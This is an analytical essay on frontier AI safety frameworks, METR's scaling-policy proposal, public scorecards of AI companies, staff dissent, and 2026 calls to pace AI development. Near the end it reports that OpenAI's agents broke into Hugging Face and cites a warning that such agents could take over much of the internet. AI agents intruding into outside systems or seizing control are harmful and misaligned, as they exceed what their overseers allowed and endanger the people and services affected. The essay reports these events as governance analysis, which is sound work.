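All three adopted thresholds, but they chose the levels themselves and described them mostly in words. Anthropic set a numerical threshold for autonomous replication, a 50% success rate on a published list of tasks. Even reviewers who welcomed OpenAI's framework worried about its levels. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a forum post from December 2023, warned that a model might be able to kill everyone without reaching Critical in any category. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Mowshowitz (2023) also thought the Critical thresholds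 were too high.

The companies' testing schedules look similar but give different amounts of protection. They are based on effective compute, the computing power a model would have taken to train if nobody had improved the techniques. Anthropic aimed for its tests to flag a model at a sixth of the effective compute at which real danger begins. If danger begins at 600 units, this sixfold buffer means the tests flag a model at 100. A model at 99 units would pass, but Anthropic planned to retest by the time effective compute had grown fourfold, to 396, well below 600. Google DeepMind planned a similar buffer but a sixfold gap between tests, so its next test might come at 594, just below 600. OpenAI had the shortest gap, twofold, but specified no buffer.

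Anthropic's promise to pause was the closest to METR's, and the company also undertook to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. OpenAI measured risk after safeguards, which is reasonable if the safeguards work, but OpenAI itself judged whether they did. Google DeepMind could respond to a warning with more precise tests instead of a pause. It also described several levels of security but had not yet decided which level each threshold required. One critic responded in 2024 with *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious*.

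METR had suggested an exception to the pause. A developer could keep scaling if rivals' scaling posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted other ways to prevent this, including intensive lobbying for regulation. But it would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic's exception was narrower in that it applied only to an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe. It also required less of the company, which would consult governments and explain itself publicly as far as possible but would not have to declare its own work unsafe. METR's proposal is a precedent for pledges that depend on competitors' behaviour, which critics attacked in 2026.

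The companies' commitments were weakest on outside checks. None of Anthropic's eight procedural commitments let an outsider audit its compliance. OpenAI promised independent audits, but its worked examples made them conditional on finding qualified auditors. OpenAI's leaders could also make decisions without hearing from the company's safety advisers. The lack of an outside veto, however, began with METR, which asked only that outsiders be able to verify and criticise. It expected compulsory audits and regulation to come later.

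Adopting a policy placed little burden on Anthropic at first, and the company assured customers that the policy would not "disrupt availability of our products". But it expected the security and testing requirements for its next safety level to become difficult constraints within a year or two.

By March 2025, eleven of the twelve developers had rules for preventing model theft, but only seven had conditions for halting development. Companies have a commercial reason to accept stronger security, since it protects their most valuable property, and to resist a pause, which loses them money. Boltanski and Chiapello's theory of absorbed criticism would predict roughly this selection, although some of the twelve were not building the most advanced models and had less reason to plan a halt. The security rules also drew on outside research. Anthropic developed its measures in consultation with RAND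 researchers who were writing a report on model theft, and Google DeepMind matched its security levels to RAND's.

METR's counts probably overstate how much of the original idea survived. Its first comparison, in August 2024, covered only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and METR then checked other companies' policies for the elements those three shared. The categories are also broad. In 2023 METR used "accountability" to mean arrangements that would let outsiders notice a broken promise, but it later counted Cohere's framework as having accountability even though the company's chief scientist has the final say on whether a product is safe.

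### What established standards would have added

Engineers had rules for managing dangerous technology long before 2023. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compares five companies' frameworks with international standards such as ISO 31000, on general risk management, and ISO 14971, on medical devices.

The most important gap is in what a threshold means. Under the standards, an organisation assesses a harm's severity and likelihood, then compares the result with criteria it has already justified. Aviation, for example, allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying. An AI framework instead specifies which model capabilities require the company to add safeguards. It rarely includes an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is once a model has those capabilities, so readers can't tell whether a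 "High" rating in biology represents as much risk as one in cybersecurity.

The standards would also have required companies to search systematically for unexpected dangers, whereas most frameworks start from a fixed list. They call for enough staff and money to do the work, and for the managers who handle a risk to be separate from the people who oversee them.

The frameworks were ahead of general standards on some points. Ziosi and colleagues found that several companies used quick early tests to decide when a deeper assessment was necessary, which general standards rarely include. Some had channels for reporting serious incidents or let outsiders stress-test their safeguards. Standards bodies may take five years to review a text, and they wrote most of the relevant standards before general-purpose AI existed. Their methods also require estimates of likelihood that nobody can yet make well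 for an AI-assisted biological attack.

### The objection that the policies excuse further scaling

Some safety advocates thought METR had given companies a respectable reason to keep building. AISafety.info's *What are Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)?* lists their main complaints: the policies relieve pressure for regulation, shift the burden of proof away from developers, and amount to a promise to solve the hard problems later. Anthropic's policy did postpone one hard problem by leaving the safeguards for its fourth safety level undefined until the company reached the third.

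Siméon Campos, the founder of the nonprofit SaferAI, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023) that companies had skipped the step of deciding how much risk was tolerable. He later co-wrote the Oxford comparison with Ziosi, so that study develops his earlier criticism and should not count as independent confirmation of it.

Evan Hubinger, who worked at Anthropic, replied in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) that campaigners for a pause had no coherent policy, while rules that tied further scaling to test results were concrete and available. Christiano wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that he believed voluntary policies made effective regulation more likely, and that he would otherwise have had significant reservations about them. He also agreed that a global, well-enforced pause could reduce the risk further.

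METR also changed its text. *ARC Evals responsible scaling practices*, a forum copy of the original, described the policies as "one of the most promising paths forward". In October 2023 METR made a more modest claim, adding that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend them as a substitute for regulation. In a footnote, it attributed the change to worried readers. The critics' influence is therefore unusually well documented, but they changed only how METR described the proposal, and its terms stayed the same.

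Later events support part of METR's case. The European Union's code of practice and California's law now call for large developers to publish safety frameworks, so the voluntary policies did serve as practice for later rules. But the rules leave much of the choice of thresholds to the companies, as critics had feared. Nobody knows whether stricter rules would have come sooner if the companies had published nothing.

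### The objection that AI safety displaced real safety engineering

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, deny that speculative threats to human existence should determine how society judges AI. METR and many of the people calling for a pause assumed that they should. Khlaaf and West argue that since the Cold War, societies have had accepted limits on the risk from nuclear and other safety-critical systems, and engineers must show that a new system stays within them. AI companies and AI safety organisations have instead set their own tolerances, citing an arms race as well as existential risk. Khlaaf and West call this replacement of established methods and terms with vaguer ones "safety revisionism". Their main concern is military AI, where a lower standard can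 kill people.

The early policies borrowed ideas from safety practices in other fields. Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels loosely on the biosafety levels of laboratories, and compared its policy to the testing of cars and aircraft before sale. But Anthropic certified itself, with no equivalent of the aviation regulator that can refuse to certify an aircraft. It also acknowledged that its higher levels described systems nobody had built, whereas biosafety levels cover germs that scientists can study. Google DeepMind borrowed the term "safety case", which in engineering means a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Its framework left the company to decide what target a safety case must meet.

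Defenders of the frameworks can reply that engineering standards are hard to apply to AI models. A failure rate makes sense for a machine with a defined job and a long record. A general-purpose model has neither, and people who misuse it will change their methods when a safeguard stops them. An engineer might answer that a system should not be used for a job unless someone can show it is safe for that purpose.

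That answer is strongest for weapons and nuclear plants, where a looser vocabulary could weaken existing strict rules. It is harder to argue that METR displaced stricter standards for chatbots, because no regulator was applying any in 2023. The two groups of critics also have different goals. Khlaaf and West want developers to meet existing standards for each use, while many pause advocates think the most advanced systems are too dangerous to build for now.

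### Friends, funders and former colleagues

METR's proposal came from outside the companies, but people who worked on it had ties to them. Christiano had worked at OpenAI with several of Anthropic's founders. He was also one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company's board must consult before changing the policy. METR thanked Holden Karnofsky for help with the proposal's framing and language. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025. He had earlier led Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded the Alignment Research Center. Open Philanthropy's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic.

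Such ties help companies adopt outsiders' ideas. People who have trained large models know what a company can measure and when it could stop training, so they can draft text that its staff can use. They also have friends at the company who will argue for it. Anthropic's promise to pause was substantial on paper, and it may owe as much to employees who already agreed with Christiano as to any outside pressure.

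The same ties can lead evaluators to soften their demands before making them. Evaluators need companies to give them access to models, and they may hesitate to propose something they expect former colleagues to refuse. METR took no payment for its early evaluations, but it depended on free access and computing credits. In its original text, METR said it wanted policies that "aren't unduly burdensome". Shared assumptions may matter more than this caution, because someone who believes that careful companies should stay at the frontier is unlikely to propose a rule that would remove them from it.

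There is no sign that METR made a concession in exchange for access. SaferAI, which had fewer ties to the companies, asked for more, as one would expect if close ties lead groups to demand less. But people with milder views are also more willing to work with companies, so those views may have led to the ties.

### The companies start drafting together

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, two months before METR's proposal, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Once its members had their own frameworks, the Forum began publishing reports on how to write and apply them, covering thresholds, tests, safeguards and third-party assessments.

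Google DeepMind has changed the sources it cites in its footnotes. In 2024 it listed METR's original proposal. In the third version of its framework, from 2025, it replaced this with a METR page that collects companies' policies, and added the Forum's technical reports. Microsoft says in its framework that it will help develop best practice through the Forum. Even Ziosi and colleagues relied on the Forum to explain what a safety framework is.

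Developers have good reasons to work together on this. They know things about their models that outsiders don't, and common methods would make their test results easier to compare. But the Forum's members also share an interest in standards that all of them can meet, and the Forum cannot punish a member that ignores its advice. King and Lenox found that, under similar conditions, the chemical industry's code did not speed up improvement.

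Outside researchers have also kept drafting framework text. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a sample policy written from the point of view of an imaginary developer. METR based it mainly on the European Union's code of practice and secondarily on its own comparison of company policies. It released the text into the public domain, so a company can copy whole passages without credit, which may make METR's influence harder to trace.

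## Public scorecards and whether companies respond to them

Scorecards make critics' influence easier to trace than sample policies do. A critic grades each company against published criteria and repeats the exercise later, so readers can see which demands a company met and which it ignored. Repeated grading also offers a way to test Boltanski and Chiapello's theory of absorbed criticism.

Researchers at Stanford and other US universities run the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which gives AI developers one point for each of 100 kinds of information they make public, such as how much energy it took to train a model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, which took a year to produce. The researchers wrote the criteria, had outsiders review them, and asked 23 companies to report on their own practices. Seven companies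 did, and the researchers compiled reports on six more from public documents, with help from an AI agent. Two people scored each item independently and agreed 89% of the time.

Every company then saw its draft score and could reply before publication. On average, companies clarified or updated 19 items, and their scores rose by almost 10 points. The team used what it learned from each edition to revise the next.

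Press coverage of scorecards is supposed to put pressure on companies. Fortune (2023) listed the companies' scores in the first edition and called Amazon's 12 "strikingly low", but noted that Amazon had not yet put the model on general release. In Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Rishi Bommasani, who helped lead the project, hoped that comparison with competitors would motivate companies to improve. Researchers at SaferAI, the nonprofit that produced the study of twelve safety frameworks, suggest two more mechanisms. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) argue that reputation affects recruitment and relations with regulators, and that when one company makes a promise, it is harder for a rival to claim that the same promise is impractical.

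### An audit with a comparison group

The best evidence that public grading changes companies comes from audits of face-analysis software. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how well three companies' programs could tell men's faces from women's in photographs of 1,270 members of African and European parliaments. The programs made few mistakes with lighter-skinned men but many with darker-skinned women. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added two companies not named in the first audit.

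| Company | Named in the first audit | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Same, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and then did better than Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not named. This comparison is stronger evidence than timing alone, because Amazon and Kairos sold similar products in the same market. But nobody had tested those two companies in 2017, so they may have been improving too, from a worse start. The sample was also very small, at five companies, and the researchers had not chosen at random which ones to name.

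An error rate is much easier to change than a governance policy. Engineers can add more varied photographs to the training data, retrain the model and check the result the same day, which improves the product without reducing any executive's authority. A rule that lets a safety committee block a release takes power away from managers, and it may be years before anyone learns whether it works. The audit had less effect on who could use the software than on its error rates. Amazon disputed the researchers' method and did not pause police use of its face recognition until June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd.

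### What the AI scorecards measure

| Scorecard | What it covers | Who sets the scores | Latest results here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | 100 kinds of public information | Academic researchers | 14 to 95 out of 100 (December 2025) |
| AI Safety Index | Policies, tests and conduct in six areas | A panel of outside experts | F to C+ (July 2026) |
| SaferAI's study | The text of 12 safety frameworks | SaferAI's researchers | 8% to 34% (2025 frameworks) |

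SaferAI graded the frameworks on four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. A company got 0% on a criterion if its framework did not mention the practice, and up to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Writing that the company "will" do something earned a higher score than writing that it "may consider" doing it.

Companies did worst at analysing risk, which includes stating how much risk they will accept. OpenAI scored highest there, at 28%. Eight of the twelve companies scored 0% for committing to look for dangers that nobody had listed yet, and the other four scored 10%. The median score for safeguards against losing control of an AI system was 6%. No company promised to let outside evaluators write reports without interference.

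Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a framework combining the best existing answer to each criterion would score 51%, almost three times the median. On governance it would score 75%, against a median of 20%. Most companies could therefore improve a good deal by copying their peers. However, 24 of the 65 best answers came from companies outside the five leading developers. A company that does not build the most dangerous models may find it easy to promise measures it will never have to carry out.

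The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers more subjects. The institute's staff collect public evidence and survey the companies, and experts then grade each area. By July 2026, the index had 37 indicators, covering frameworks as well as subjects such as whistleblowing, lobbying, reported harms and military work.

The Future of Life Institute's scorecard covers more than SaferAI's, which can change how companies rank. SaferAI put Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%, partly because Meta's framework described its threat scenarios in more detail. In December 2025 the institute's panel gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a D. Agreement between the two scorecards about frameworks is not independent confirmation, because the institute uses SaferAI's indicators for that area and in July 2025 also imported its assessment.

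### Why the transparency scores rose and fell

| Edition | Companies scored | Average | Highest | Companies that sent reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | None requested |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | 14 of 19 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | 7 of 23 |

The first two editions used the same criteria but different methods. In 2023 the researchers scored what companies had already published. In 2024 they asked companies for reports, which could include information the companies had not published before. On average, each company disclosed new information on almost 17 criteria. This information accounted for roughly half the points of AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer.

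The companies published the information in documents they wrote for the index, which is good evidence of influence. Some of it was easy to disclose. Several companies stated that they had not used human labour to create training data, or explained how they enforced their rules for users. Others disclosed something more valuable, revealing for the first time how much computing power they had used.

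Much of the 17-point fall in the average score in 2025 came from changes to the test. Wan and colleagues kept only 9 of the 100 criteria unchanged and wrote 55 new ones. A developer could previously earn a point for describing a model's abilities as broadly as "text generation", but now had to list the abilities it had specifically trained into the model. The researchers also added four companies, all with low scores. Without them, the average would have been 49, so they account for nearly half of the fall.

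Some companies became less open. AI21 Labs disclosed its model's training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, although the harder criteria make it difficult to say how much of this was a change in behaviour. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the share of contacted companies that agreed to send a report fell from 74% to 30%. Anthropic and Mistral each sent one in 2024 but not in 2025.

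IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list. IBM sells mainly to other businesses, as do Writer and AI21 Labs, which came second and third. But one company that declined to take part said this kind of transparency was not appropriate for enterprise-focused companies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. That would limit what any scorecard can achieve, and xAI, which tied for last with 14, does not seem to have been much concerned about a low rank.

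Large developers also have reasons to withhold information even when they are publicly ranked. Copyright holders are suing several of them over training data, and disclosing details about computing power may help competitors.

### What companies did with the AI Safety Index's recommendations

The experts' grades run from F, worth 0, to A+, worth 4.3. They have changed little at the top.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
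|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
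| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | F (0.33) |

Small changes in grade mean little, because the panel's membership and some indicators changed between editions. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C on a score difference of 0.03, and one passage in the 2026 edition still gives it a C+. DeepSeek rose from F to D and fell back to F without publishing a safety framework. Part of DeepSeek's rise probably came from a change in December 2025, when the Future of Life Institute began giving reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation and they praised practices that Chinese law required.

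The recommendations tell us more than the grades, because they can be compared with what companies did next.

| Request | When, and to whom | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the full whistleblowing policy | July 2025: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | Anthropic had published one. Google DeepMind and Meta had shared details or related procedures. xAI had not published one. |
| Answer the institute's survey | December 2025: Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud | Meta answered. |
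| Publish or strengthen a safety framework | July 2025: xAI, Zhipu AI, DeepSeek | xAI had published a final version. The other two had none. |
| Make danger thresholds measurable | December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | The institute repeated the request to all three. |
| Lobby less against state safety laws | December 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind | The institute asked both to bring their policy positions into line with their safety commitments. |
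| Publish a concrete plan for controlling AI as capable as humans | July 2025: all companies | Reviewers found no credible plan at any company. |

Most of the requests that companies granted were for information, and they granted only some of those. They did not grant the requests that would have restricted their decisions. This fits Boltanski and Chiapello's theory, but it would also happen if companies did the easy things first.

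The survey is the clearest case of direct influence, since a company has no other reason to fill it in. OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI answered in the summer of 2025, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined them that autumn. Meta followed in 2026, but xAI stopped answering that year. Completing the questionnaire also takes little effort, and it raises a company's grade because the institute counts it as an indicator.

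The whistleblowing policies matter more to employees, but pressures other than the Future of Life Institute's may also explain them. California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, requires large developers to give staff an anonymous way to report serious dangers. The institute held up OpenAI's openness as the standard in July 2025, but according to the institute, OpenAI had published its policy only after journalists revealed its restrictive non-disparagement terms.

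xAI's new framework shows how a company can meet a request and still promise less. The institute listed its publication as progress. When Stelling and colleagues compared it with xAI's draft from February 2025, they found that xAI had dropped a commitment to have outsiders attack its safeguards and had changed "would" to "may" throughout. It had also removed thresholds that its latest model, Grok 4, exceeded. Google DeepMind lost points for weaker wording when it revised its framework in 2025. SaferAI had been publishing ratings since 2024, and they evidently did not deter either company.

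Praise did not guarantee that a company would keep a practice that cost it money. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's panel commended Anthropic as the only company to run a trial with human participants to learn how much its model could help with bioterrorism. The institute also praised it for not training on user data. By December Anthropic had left the trial out of its latest risk assessment and begun training on users' conversations by default. According to the institute, as of July 2026 no company had run such a trial for the flagship model under review.

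Companies can disclose more about their conduct without changing it. Most of the US developers had promised the White House to protect their models from theft, but an earlier study found that by the end of 2024, 11 of 16 signatories had published nothing about how they did so. In the 2025 transparency index, 8 of 13 companies described their measures. The two groups of companies differ, but Wan and colleagues attribute some of the new disclosures to their index. A published description lets outsiders ask better questions about a company's security, but it is not evidence that the security has improved.

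### Objections to the scores

Critics can object that a scorecard reflects the views of its funders. The Future of Life Institute campaigns against the race to superintelligence, and one indicator in its scorecard is whether a company has endorsed the institute's own statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Its largest donor, the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, gave it cryptocurrency worth about $665 million in 2021.

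The Future of Life Institute says in its defence that independent experts assign the grades, and that it chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. The panel is independent of the companies, but some members campaign for regulation themselves, and the institute decides what evidence they see. The statement probably has little effect on the overall grade. It is one of ten indicators in one of six areas, so it would account for less than 2% of the grade if reviewers weighted indicators and areas equally. Donors don't seem to get favours either. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015, and his company xAI received an F in 2026.

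University researchers have ties to the industry too. Kevin Klyman, one of the leaders of the 2025 transparency index, took a job at Google in October 2025. The team said it had finalised the scores before then, and a colleague reviewed Klyman's contributions.

Subjective grading is a more serious problem for the safety scorecards than for the transparency index, which mostly records whether information is public. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people could disagree about whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%. To limit subjectivity, two researchers made the initial assessments, two more reviewed them, and the team published its reasoning for all 780 scores. Even so, the paper gives G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, 38% for governance in one place and 42% in another. A one-point gap, such as the one between Meta and Google DeepMind, is therefore too small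 to rely on. The Future of Life Institute publishes averages and keeps individual grades confidential, which protects reviewers but prevents readers from seeing how much the reviewers disagreed.

All three scorecards depend heavily on what companies choose to publish, so a careful company that publishes little can score lower than a careless one that writes well. SaferAI responds that companies should publicly document the practices on its list, so a thin framework deserves a low score whatever the company does internally. That is a fair reply if the aim is to judge accountability, but the score doesn't measure how safe a company is. xAI's framework, for example, promised to share evaluation results, but xAI then released Grok 4 without the usual document describing its tests.

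Searchers also miss relevant information. The AI agent that helped with the transparency index found information that the researchers had overlooked on an average of 13 criteria per company, and missed information they had found on 8. Combining the two sets of results reduced the problem for that edition. Scorecards that rely on people alone may say that some companies have not disclosed information when they have.

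### Writing to the criteria

Once a company knows the criteria, it can write a policy to satisfy them. This is mostly harmless for a transparency index, which is meant to get companies to disclose information. It is riskier for safety frameworks, because SaferAI checks whether a framework describes a practice but cannot tell whether the practice is any good. A company could score well by setting a clear threshold that is far too high to catch a dangerous model, or by promising an annual audit and hiring a lenient auditor.

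G42 is the nearest to a documented case of a company responding to a scorecard. SaferAI helped write G42's framework and disclosed this in the study. G42 came third of twelve companies with 24%, ahead of Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. It scored 90% for having a management committee on risk, where ten of the other eleven scored 0%, and it had the highest score for external audits. These scores might reflect a conflict of interest, or they might simply be the result of taking expert advice. Evidence that the committee had delayed a model, or that an auditor had criticised one, would help show whether G42 changed its practices as well as its framework.

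Scorecard designers can change their criteria, as the Stanford team did in 2025, but then scores become much harder to compare from year to year. SaferAI has chosen to keep its method fixed, which makes it easier to track progress but also easier for companies to learn what earns a high score. It also publishes suggested improvements for every company and criterion, which gives policy writers a list of what to add to the text.

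Audits like Raji and Buolamwini's are better protected against this, because if a company trains its software to recognise the photographs in a known test, an auditor can collect new ones. But finding out whether a safety policy works requires access to the company's models, records and staff, not just its website.

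## Staff dissent and the call for a pause

Employees have access that outside graders lack, but until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company and to keep that promise secret. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned that spring because he no longer trusted OpenAI to act responsibly, refused to sign, which he said put about 85% of his family's net worth at risk.

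The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox in mid-May. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision, and that it embarrassed him. Piper then published company documents containing the provision and his signature. Within about a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity. It also released them from the promise, except where both sides had agreed not to criticise each other.

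The article almost certainly caused this. OpenAI changed its terms within days, its chief executive was clearly responding to the article, and no rival or legislature was pushing for the same change. OpenAI also gave up little. If it had never enforced the clause, it lost only the ability to threaten people with it, though that threat may have kept them quiet.

### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies for four protections, arguing that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because they mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the dangers of AI were not yet regulated.

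| Protection requested | What companies had adopted by late 2026 | Uptake |
|---|---|---|
| No agreements that bar criticism about risk, and no threats to earned pay | OpenAI had dropped its exit clause before the letter appeared. Anthropic said in July 2024 that it would not enforce similar clauses against people raising safety concerns, and put a limit on such clauses in its October 2024 policy. | Largely in full at these two |
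| An anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body | OpenAI has an anonymous hotline, and Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its safety policy anonymously. The independent body is missing. | Narrowed |
| Freedom to criticise in public while protecting trade secrets | Staff do this, but companies have put few guarantees in writing. | Mostly in practice |
| No retaliation for publishing confidential information about risks once other routes have failed | No leading developer is known to have promised this. | Refused |

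OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, and Anthropic later published its own. As of July 2026, the Future of Life Institute had found no full policy from Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. The letter's signatories can claim less credit for these policies than Piper's sources can for the exit terms, because the companies also faced legal pressure. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained about OpenAI's agreements to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which can fine companies for silencing whistleblowers. California later required large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel.

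The companies gave more protection to concerns raised internally than to public disclosure. A hotline lets managers hear about a problem first and decide what to do. Of the four protections, only the fourth would clearly take a decision away from the company, because it would let an employee decide that the public should see a document.

The third protection had its largest test in July 2026, when staff across the industry signed a statement about the speed of AI development. Their employers agreed with them, so it was not a very hard test of the protection.

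### From a pause to pacing

The demand to slow down began outside the companies. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose one if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, who incorporated xAI that same month. No leading developer paused.

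The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" made a much smaller request, asking the US government to back international work on tools for slowing AI research done by AI. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures (the total eventually reached 1,386) and stressed that the employees wanted the means to slow down later, not a slowdown now. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, report that signatories came from every frontier AI company in the United States, and that the official accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic posted messages of support.

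Some signatories wanted to go further. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and called for a coordinated slowdown, according to Axios. Altman himself said developers might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt. He was speaking after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an incident he said he had felt "viscerally".

The resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, in early September drew far more attention than the petition had. In his statement, he said that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (Prothom Alo, *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*). He predicted "superhuman systems that can hack anything" (Nairametrics, *Anthropic CEO warns AI race is moving faster than humanity can control*, 2026). In *ModelTalk*, a conversation with Schneider and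 Lambert, Jasmine Sun noted that even the musicians Sheryl Crow and Maggie Rogers were posting about it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* a few days later, on 12 September. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) says that Amodei repeated Coxon's diagnosis almost point by point without naming him, and disagreed with him only about the remedy.

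Anthropic had promised some response before Coxon resigned. On 2 September, Fortune (2026) quoted a blog post in which the company said that some of its senior leaders had signed the employees' petition and that it would "say more in the coming weeks" about how it would contribute. Coxon may still have affected the date or tone of the response. The evidence that the petition influenced Amodei is stronger, since he borrowed its phrase for his title and linked to its website. However, he did not list it among his reasons, and because senior leaders signed it, it is hard to say whether employees were influencing leaders or the reverse.

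### What Amodei agreed to in September

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, which had persuaded him that a more capable group of agents that behaved just as badly could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

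He used "pacing" to mean making sure that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators can confirm it. He wrote that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". A coordinated strategy, he wrote, would give companies this time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

That second phrase answers the most obvious commercial objection. A company that slows down alone loses customers, investors and researchers to its rivals, so none of them wants to go first, as Rodriguez (2026) argues in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*. If everyone slows together, the order stays the same, which suits the companies in front. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thought that Anthropic and OpenAI were by then so far ahead that other companies would struggle to catch up.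 The sentence could therefore reflect either sincere concern about safety or a market leader's wish to protect its position.

Amodei also defended his earlier opposition to the 2023 pause, which he wrote "made little sense" because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. This argument has some merit, since researchers cannot easily learn how a system deceives its monitors before any system is able to.

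But the 2023 letter proposed using the pause for laboratories and independent experts to write shared safety protocols, with outsiders checking compliance, while governments built up the capacity to regulate. None of that required a model that could hack. Amodei's own plan in 2026 began with outside evaluators and common safety standards, so his argument works against a pause for alignment experiments but much less well against a pause for building institutions.

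Anthropic committed to acting alone on only one of the plan's three steps, the evaluators. The second step, coordination among companies in democratic countries, included limits on the pace of progress. Amodei said this step would need government support because some forms of coordination were legally difficult. The third step was coordination with authoritarian governments. President Trump's first response was that "whoever wins AI wins", and Chinese state media dismissed the proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance, according to Alberto. Amodei narrowed the demand from a halt to a slower pace, then deferred most of the narrower demand until others agreed.

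### What changed in November

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced steps that did not depend on anyone else. Anthropic had delayed training of its next model by at least six weeks, moving the start of pretraining (the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data) from November to January. It would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable. This wait did not apply to work on alignment, security and safety. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

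Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no incident caused the delay and that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Mowshowitz puts the company's September headcount at about 5,300 in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so these employees were roughly 2% of the staff, though they included some senior technical leaders.

Anthropic gave up time and possibly revenue by delaying its models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as calling the setbacks in launching models "costly delays", which is plausible given the company's finances. More than 80% of its revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. It also owes at least $417 billion for chips and servers, however the business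 performs. The company can afford a short release pause, but a long one would hurt it financially. Depending on how long it lasts, the release pause could cost more than the training delay that made the headlines.

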